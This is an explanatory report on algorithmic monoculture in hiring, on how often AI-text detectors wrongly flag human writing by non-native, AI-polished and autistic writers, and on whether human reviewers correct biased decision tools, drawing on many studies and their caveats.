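Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Pymetrics is a small example. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2023 more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from another vendor, HireVue.

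The usual complaint about monoculture is that it takes away second chances. A manager with an odd dislike does limited harm, because the next manager has other dislikes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) concede in *Picking on the Same Person* that managers also agree with one another, whether because companies want the same skills or because they share the same prejudices. Some applicants also deserve to be turned down everywhere, such as those who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam. But companies' needs and prejudices vary, so someone rejected by one company may still be hired by another, a chance that a single shared system would remove.

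In the researchers' experiments, models that shared training data failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models adapted from one shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and depended on how the researchers had adapted it. This matters because vendors can now build résumé screeners on the same few language models. The pymetrics records can't show how alike such screeners are, because the tool scored games and the records end in 2022.

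A second complaint is that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than what each firm would use alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Every firm has a reason to switch to the more accurate tool, and then they all make the same mistakes.

Peng and Garg (2023) extended this to many firms in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, simulating 25 firms with 500 openings and 1,000 applicants. When each firm judged applicants separately, almost all the hires were strong candidates, even though each judgement was noisy. Every applicant got 25 scores, and a strong candidate's best score was nearly always higher than a weak one's. When all the firms shared one judgement, a strong candidate with an unlucky score missed out everywhere. The advantage of separate judgements depends on errors being independent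 and rarely extreme, but real employers share many of their errors.

### A reply: the same number of jobs

In April 2026, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who had co-written the 2021 proof, published a defence, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. It starts from Peng and Garg's point that if the number of jobs is fixed, employers' use of the same algorithm leaves no more people without a job.

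Suppose two firms have one job each and the same three people apply to both. If both firms rank them Ana, Ben, Cara, the first firm hires Ana, the second hires Ben because Ana has taken the first job, and Cara is left out. If the second firm had ranked Cara first, it would have hired her and Ben would have been left out. Either way, one person doesn't get a job. Rejection by the first firm didn't mean rejection by both, because the second firm had fewer applicants to choose from.

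This doesn't contradict the pymetrics findings, which are about recommendations rather than hires. The tool uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and can recommend or reject any number of people, while an employer with 100 posts will hire about 100 whatever the software does. Hedden and Raghavan say that a fixed cut-off makes monoculture look more exclusionary only if passing it means getting a job, in which case the comparison depends on there being more jobs without monoculture. They also doubt that getting past the software is worth much to someone who isn't hired, though they accept that it can bring confidence or interview practice.

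The disagreement is therefore partly about what employers owe an applicant. Hedden and Raghavan describe an argument by Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the pymetrics study. She holds that people whom a system screens out everywhere could reasonably reject it if there were an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness to each firm's screening. If a hearing by a person has value in itself, the 4% are worse off even if total employment is unchanged. If only jobs matter, we can learn little about harm from the records, since they don't show who was hired.

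The reply is weaker on who gets left out. Peng and Garg found that monoculture shifts exclusion towards people whom employers would have hired with perfect information, but they say their results do not address racial bias. Hedden and Raghavan do consider groups, but only how likely a whole group is to end up jobless. Sharing one algorithm makes that more likely if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom. If none does, sharing one is safer, because a mixture of algorithms can still exclude a group by accident. Neither case resembles the pymetrics data, in which about half of Black applicants got a recommendation, but Black applicants fell far behind in particular jobs. Hedden and Raghavan's better point is that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers only because one company held all the records.

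Another version of the complaint is that monoculture leaves some people with no chance at all, while a mixture of algorithms gives everybody some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that giving everybody a chance isn't always fairer. Suppose the fair chances are 90% for the stronger of two applicants and 10% for the weaker. A shared algorithm that always picks the stronger applicant is 10 percentage points away from the fair chance for each of them, while a mixture that amounts to a coin toss is 40 points away.

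They also reply to the worry that the same people will lose out year after year. Any decent algorithm, they argue, would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and one that judged people only on fixed traits would be a caricature. Pymetrics is closer to that caricature than they allow, because for 330 days nothing an applicant learns or does can change the record its models use. That is less than a year, but long enough to cover most of a job search.

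Their model also assumes that everyone applies to every firm and that software makes the final choice. Real firms hire at different times, and if they all pursue the same few candidates, some searches may fail and leave jobs unfilled. That would violate the assumption of a fixed number of jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan call for more research on it.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most persuasive. An employer finds out how good people are only by hiring them. If employers share an algorithm that underrates someone early on, nobody hires that person and the mistake is never discovered, whereas an employer using a different algorithm might have taken the risk. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate information identified the best workers more reliably than firms that shared one equally good source. Pooling all that information into one algorithm led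 to even better hires, but they admit that collecting it might cost too much.

Bana's advice to employers would address part of this more cheaply. She recommends letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, regardless of their scores, and seeing how they do. Employers would then consider some people whom every model rejects, and would learn whether the scores predict anything.

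## Whose writing do AI-text detectors wrongly flag?

A wrong flag from an AI-text detector can lead to an accusation of cheating. In 2023, detectors wrongly flagged writing by people who use English as a second language far more often than writing by native speakers. The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag writing done without AI, but they often flag human writing that a chatbot has polished. Free detectors range from almost never flagging human work to almost always flagging it.

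### Three ways to spot machine text

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts AI-text detectors, which look for traces of this process, into three kinds.

**Token-statistics detectors** run a text through a language model and record how probable the model rates each word, given the words before it. A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is low when a text is easy to predict. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

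perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.004, and the fourth root of 1/0.004 is about 4. This is the text's perplexity, and it means the text was as hard to predict as choices between four equally likely words. If the last word had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be about 12.6. The detector flags texts whose perplexity is too low. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much the sentences vary in length and structure, because machine text tends to vary less.

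**Zero-shot detectors** also use a language model's probabilities, but they compare them with a baseline. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. This should help avoid wrongly flagging texts such as recipes, which are predictable whoever writes them.

**Classifiers**, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learn from large collections of text labelled as human or machine. Developers don't specify which features to look for, so classifiers use whatever distinguishes the two groups.

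Perplexity-based detection fails badly on text from the language model's training data, because the model can easily predict it. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) notes that several detectors flagged the US Constitution as AI-written. When the science blogger Janelle Shane tested her own 2019 book in late 2022, one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026).

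If all the human texts used to train a classifier come from one website and all the machine texts from another source, it can tell them apart by recognizing the website rather than the writing. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) found that in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents, knowing only a document's source was typically enough to separate human from machine text perfectly. Formatting also mattered. In one case, removing only the emphasis markers changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human".

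### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, produced the best-known evidence that detectors treat groups unequally. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

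The researchers suspected that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity. They tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57%.

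The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the headline comparison because it changed only the wording of the same essays. The Chinese TOEFL candidates and American 13-year-olds in the comparison differ in age, task and topic as well as first language. But the researchers acknowledged serious limits in their study, as the samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

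The explanation may not apply to other languages either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. One possible reason is that learners' mistakes make a text harder to predict, while their smaller vocabulary makes it easier, and the balance between these effects differs by language.

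Figures close to those Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 still circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, gives a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. These rates don't match the test results published in 2026 for commercial detectors.

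### Thirteen free detectors on the same manuscripts

Wordvice, a company that edits academic English, keeps each draft that a non-native speaker sends in, along with the version that its native-speaker editors return. Park and colleagues, one of whom works for Wordvice, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 of these pairs. The researchers counted any flag on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 as an error, because ChatGPT was not yet in common use.

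| Kind | Detector | Human drafts wrongly flagged | The same texts after human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token statistics | Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Token statistics | GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Token statistics | Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Token statistics | Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Zero-shot | Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Zero-shot | LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Zero-shot | BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
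| Zero-shot | DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Zero-shot | DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Zero-shot | Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Classifier | RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Classifier | RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Classifier | MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The exact rates are unreliable. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the cut-off for each detector. The four rates near 100% probably reflect this method as much as the detectors. The paper also gives a second set of rates for the same years, in which RADAR wrongly flagged 76% instead of 88%, and MAGE 22% instead of 17%.

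The low rates are also weak evidence of accuracy, because the study included no machine-written texts and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored zero. Binoculars probably does better than such a detector. Its developers reported in 2024 that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's output while flagging 0.01% of human text, but chatbots write differently now.

The effect of editing is easier to trust because each text is compared with its own unedited version. If detectors penalized non-native style, a native-speaking editor should lower the scores. MAGE did flag fewer than half as many texts after editing, but Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more. Whether a detector's scores rose or fell, heavier editing tended to move them further. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of texts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. For most detectors the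 shifts were small, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in them.

The same human help makes a writer's text rate as more human-written on one free detector and less so on another. The study doesn't compare non-native writers with native ones, since every draft came from a non-native writer.

### Commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on real applications to a US master's programme in public policy. They obtained 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline fell one day after the release of ChatGPT, so they treated all essays submitted by then as human-written. Both detectors can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level.

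| What counts as a flag | Human essays wrongly flagged, per year | Applicants with at least one wrong flag, per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

This is good evidence, because vendors are unlikely to have trained their detectors on private admissions essays. On the strictest setting, the false-positive rates are hundreds of times lower than the 61% reported in 2023. But an admissions office that ran Pangram on its 2022 applicants' essays and treated "mixed" results as suspicious would have wrongly suspected about one applicant in eight.

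Isley and colleagues also report, in a footnote, no evidence that GPTZero made more mistakes with international applicants or with people who had taken an English test. But with error rates of 0.1% to 0.3%, there were probably only a few dozen wrong flags to compare, enough to reveal only a large gap. The applicants were also competing for places on a selective programme taught in English, so they probably wrote better English than many TOEFL candidates.

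The results changed after 2022. By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The gap is probably due to international applicants using AI more, although the programme forbade it, because the earlier essays show no sign that the detector is biased. An auditor who saw only the 2025 figures might suspect bias.

The researchers also removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes from the essays before testing them. This changed GPTZero's label for 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Some of the 865 may have contained machine-written text, but a university that uploads documents without cleaning them could get more flags than the study did.

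Other tests give reason for caution about detectors in general. Kirichenko summarizes an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) of four detectors on 1,992 passages, in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. When the auditors allowed detectors to wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human texts, only one commercial detector could still find machine text. Kirichenko also cites a 2026 evaluation of 16 detectors by Stowe and colleagues, who found that essays by English learners were flagged more often. The gap seen in 2023 therefore remains in some detectors, and a school can't assume that its own detector performs as well as the best ones.

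### When a chatbot polishes a person's text

Most of the newer evidence concerns writing that is partly human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 abstracts of published articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half came from 2013–2015, long before chatbots, and the rest from 2023–2025. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three more versions of each abstract: one with the original's prose improved, one with its prose improved using the full article for reference, and one written from the article alone.

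| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Polished by AI, with the article to hand | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

*Share of abstracts that each detector flagged.*

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 1%, and the vendors may have used old published abstracts as examples of human writing. Even so, the result is consistent with what was found for the admissions essays.

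After AI polishing, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts whose research and first draft were human. GPTZero's "AI" label is meant to cover human text that AI has rewritten, so GPTZero worked as its maker describes. Whether a flag is a mistake, however, depends on the journal's rules. It is correct if the journal bans all use of AI, but it is a false positive if authors may use AI to improve their English, because the author has done nothing wrong. The detector has no information about which rule applies or who did the research.

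A detector can have the same low error rate on unaided writing for every group and still be unfair to a group whose members more often need help with their English. Suppose a university allows polishing, and its detector flags half of polished essays and 0.2% of the others. If 20% of native speakers and 60% of non-native speakers have their essays polished, the detector flags about 10% of the native speakers' permitted work and about 30% of the non-native speakers'.

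In 2023, having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of non-native writers' essays cut the false-positive rate from 61% to 12%. The same kind of help now gets writers flagged, so a non-native student who relied on the earlier research to avoid suspicion would be more likely to attract it.

Other experiments have had similar results. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study by Wang and colleagues of letters to scientific journals. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them. Only 15% to 25% were flagged with high confidence, so a stricter setting would not have flagged most of the letters. Du and Koga object that the study treated authors at US institutions as native speakers, although many of them grew up elsewhere.

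Detector scores can also depend on which chatbot a writer uses. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, had two models enhance human-written abstracts. GPTZero gave an average AI probability of 56% to the abstracts enhanced by Gemini 2.0 Pro and 20% to those enhanced by ChatGPT o1. Two students who followed the same rule with different chatbots could therefore get very different results.

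Karr and colleagues' polishing instructions went beyond correcting grammar. They asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes. Someone who only has a chatbot fix commas may face a much lower risk than 38%. The study also covers published abstracts, which are shorter and more formal than most student essays.

Detectors are easier to defeat than to satisfy, since tools that disguise machine-written text can get most of it past them.

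### Why flags on recent abstracts aren't proven errors

In the table above, Pangram flagged 15% of the 2023–2025 originals and GPTZero flagged 9%. Karr and colleagues call these flag rates rather than false-positive rates because nobody knows which of the authors had used AI.

Flag rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. The detectors might therefore penalize the ordinary style of the humanities, but the correlations cover both original abstracts and AI rewrites, so they don't show what raises the score of an abstract written without AI.

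Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, although theologians used long words then too. If the style of the subject alone set off the detectors, they should have flagged some of those. Political scientists and theologians may instead find chatbots more useful for improving their prose. Another possibility is that people who read a lot of machine text have started to write like it, which would make some recent flags errors. The data can't rule this out.

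### Autistic writers and other groups

Some autistic students and academics say people have wrongly accused them of using AI because their writing is formal or formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for evidence in about 60,000 Reddit posts. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with posts from general forums, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2 text.

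The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged short posts more often, and those from the autism forums were shorter, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjusting for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it amounts to about five extra flags per thousand posts. Group membership is also a guess, since anybody can post in either kind of forum. Chambers and Kelley argue that the resulting mix-ups make the groups look more alike and so hide part of the real gap. Their argument assumes that the groups differed only in who wrote the posts, but they also differed in topic. Low perplexity, the usual explanation, can't account for the extra flags, because the autism posts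 were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others.

Some products on the market may be OpenAI's 2019 detector under a new name. When the researchers tried another free detector they found online, it returned the same scores as OpenAI's, to two decimal places. The RoBERTa detector in Park and colleagues' table comes from the same 2019 release, and it flagged 93% of human manuscripts, compared with under 2% of Reddit posts in this study. Either it performs far worse on academic prose, or the two teams set it up differently.

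Evidence on other groups is thin. *BAID* (2025) provides texts for testing detectors by race, disability, age, dialect and other characteristics of the writer or the writing. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of US teenagers said somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. Such accusations can come from a teacher's hunch or a detector.

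### How many flagged writers are innocent?

The share of flags that are wrong depends on the false-positive rate and on what share of the essays AI wrote. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 900 of those.

1. AI wrote 1,000 essays, and the detector flags 900 of them.
2. People wrote the other 9,000. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 90.
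3. That makes 990 flags, of which 90, or 9%, fall on innocent writers.

With a false-positive rate of 5%, 450 of the detector's 1,350 flags are wrong, so a third of the flagged writers are innocent. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which is close to GPTZero's rate on the admissions essays.

| Share of essays that AI wrote | Innocent share of flags at a false-positive rate of 0.2% | At 1% | At 5% |
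|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 52% | 85% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

The 10% row is probably closest to current university practice. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates put AI-generated text directly into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. In the same survey, 94% used AI for assessed work in some way, so rules about permitted help affect nearly all students.

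Students also hand in more than one essay, which raises their risk of a wrong flag. In the admissions data, the risk per applicant was nearly five times the risk per essay, as expected if the errors fell almost at random. If a student writes 40 essays during a degree and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance is 4%. At the higher rate, a university that opens a case on a single flag would investigate about a third of its honest students.

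In 2023, Vanderbilt University estimated how many papers Turnitin's AI detector would wrongly flag. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, had reported a false-positive rate of about 1% for the detector. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software the previous year, so it expected about 750 false flags, and it switched the detector off. The estimate is slightly too high because it assumes that people wrote every paper, but the order of magnitude is right.

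### What vendors say in reply

Turnitin responded to the 2023 findings with its own test. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* pointed out that Liang and colleagues hadn't tested Turnitin's detector, and concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to assert a bias. Both points were fair in 2023, but a company's test of its own product is weak evidence, and none of the 2026 tests of GPTZero and Pangram described above included Turnitin.

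A common defence of detectors' mistakes is that short texts give them less to work with. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly when there is little writing to evaluate. That caveat applies to much of what people want to check, such as short exam answers, cover letters and forum posts. The 2026 results are still reassuring, since the admissions essays were only 250 to 500 words long.

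Vendors can also point to independent results. NPR describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate. Pangram found AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten machine text. Do mentions a different study, of 160 genuine student assignments, that found no false positives. That result is limited evidence on its own, because a true rate of almost 2% could produce it by chance.

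Writers object to how a flag affects the person flagged, which accuracy figures don't measure. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had run her writing sample through several detectors and told her they had flagged it. The client says she chose someone else for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids dashes and certain phrases, and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the atmosphere to "witch hunts".

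The best argument for keeping detectors is that people are worse at identifying AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each and rate how likely it was that AI had written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have correctly identified the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality and whether AI had written them. The programme did not use a detector in admissions, so applicants under suspicion had no score to dispute.

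## Does a human reviewer correct a biased tool?

A human reviewer usually corrects a biased tool only in part. In experiments, people who chose fairly on their own shifted towards a tool's biased recommendations once they saw them. Professionals working in their own field follow bad advice less often, but they also reject good advice and have biases of their own. Reviewers also can't help applicants whose files they never open.

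### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as construction manager, and eight low paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other people had rated all four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that person.

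Participants first chose candidates with no advice, then with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. The moderate level copied the rate at which three real résumé-ranking models had preferred white candidates. At the severe level, the tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Some participants saw advice that favoured white candidates, and others saw the reverse.

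Participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so one race always got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often white candidates got the extra place for the well-paid jobs. If they got it 75% of the time, 87.5% of white candidates and 62.5% of the others were picked, an impact ratio of 0.71.

| Recommendations | Advice that favoured white candidates | Choices that favoured white candidates | Resulting impact ratio |
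|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

When the tool was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its choices almost exactly, whichever race it favoured. They resisted severe bias only a little. The results for the low-paid jobs were similar.

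A low opinion of the tool did little to protect participants from its bias. When severely biased advice went against white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor still favoured those candidates 45 percentage points less often. Participants who said the advice hadn't mattered to them shifted by only 4 points when severe bias matched US stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. They may have recognized the familiar prejudice and missed the unfamiliar one. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

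The experiment may overstate how much a biased tool sways decisions in a personnel department. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants with no preference might sensibly have let the tool break the tie. Few participants were recruiters, and not all were paying attention. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, though the tool never recommended that person. The "moderate" bias was also much larger than the gaps that recent audits have found in chat models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tool can sway close calls, but weaker evidence about cases where one candidate is clearly better.

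### What makes a reviewer more independent

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also did this, and their evidence of automation bias was much weaker than that of the other six.

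Stakes probably explain part of this. Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and face no penalty for a wrong answer. A hiring manager has to work with whoever gets the job. But the manager never meets the people the tool wrongly rejected, so has less incentive to check rejections than recommendations.

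Expertise also helps reviewers resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, who each identified something and then saw an AI's opinion. The cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as the public, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, in which experts tended to discount even good recommendations and novices followed poor ones. How expert people feel seems to matter most. A confident reviewer is therefore less likely to be misled by a biased tool or corrected by a fair one.

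*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research which found that even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI might default to its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

The effect of time pressure is clearest in an experiment on pathologists. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Although the time limit didn't make this more frequent, it made them rely more on the AI, and their mistakes were larger. Recruiters with hundreds of applications to review face similar time pressure.

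Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that those who form a view first use the advice more appropriately and decide more accurately.

### How much of the bias gets through

Researchers measure the pull of advice with the "weight of advice". If a person's first estimate is *I*, the advice is *A* and the final estimate is *F*, then:

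weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

A teacher who would give an essay 8 out of 10, sees that the software gave it 6, and settles on 7 has given the software's mark a weight of 0.5. The final mark is F = (1 − weight) × I + weight × A, where I is the teacher's initial mark and A is the software's. If the teacher's initial marks are fair and the software marks one group 2 points too low, that group's final marks are too low by 2 × weight.

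The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved 54%. At those rates, the 2-point penalty would still be 0.6 or 1.1 points after a fair-minded teacher's review. If a school has a strict pass mark, even the smaller penalty could fail many more students from one group than from the other.

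The calculation assumes that the teacher forms an independent first opinion, but a teacher who sees the 6 first may never arrive at the 8.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The study was closer to real practice than the American experiment, though the jobs and loans were still artificial. The professionals chose one person from each pair of candidates, who had earlier done a short arithmetic task or played a trust game, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

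Some participants decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two tools. The first tool ignored gender and nationality. The second used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned people using the second tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants chose the better-graded person only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart, and they followed the fair tool no more than the biased one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the biased tool still changed the results, as participants with it favoured men while those who decided alone had favoured women.

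A biased tool can skew a reviewer's decisions with only a little influence if it always favors the same group. For example, a reviewer choosing between a man and a woman might be equally likely to pick either in nine out of ten pairs, and follow the tool in the tenth. If the tool always prefers the man, men are chosen in 55% of pairs and women in 45%, so women are chosen 0.82 times as often as men. Someone reading the decisions one at a time would not notice the bias.

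The fair tool removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, because participants overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants each preferred applicants of their own nationality. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a tool.

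### Judgement without a tool

The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested worked without a detector. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have picked the AI one only about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70). That figure assumes GPTZero's labels are correct, which is reasonable given its low error rate on older essays. The officers also differed from one another, and one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human".

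The officers rated an essay about 0.11 points lower on a six-point quality scale for each one-point rise in their suspicion of AI use, also measured on a six-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for suspicion, GPTZero's label made no detectable difference to the rating. An applicant who wrote their own essay but sounded like a chatbot would therefore have lost about as much as one who had used a chatbot.

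In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each essay that GPTZero flagged was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics. For the typical applicant with flagged essays, the total difference was about 3.5 points. The programme banned AI, so some penalty may have been deserved, but it had no systematic procedure for detecting or punishing violations. Unmeasured differences between applicants could also explain part of the gap.

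Removing a biased tool doesn't guarantee a fair decision, because officers may then rely on their own hunches, which are harder for an auditor to measure than the tool's error.

### Recruiters and an algorithm together

The best evidence from real recruiting comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search for more, or skip it and search on their own. They contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

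Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A result of 1 means equal rates.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top picks, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters searching alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first, all contacts | 0.85 |
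| – contacts chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters and the algorithm together did best, but choosing from the algorithm's list did slightly worse than ignoring it. The improvement came from the recruiters' own searches afterwards. Kaya and Bogers suggest that inspecting the list improved these searches, perhaps because recruiters were aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse shortlist.

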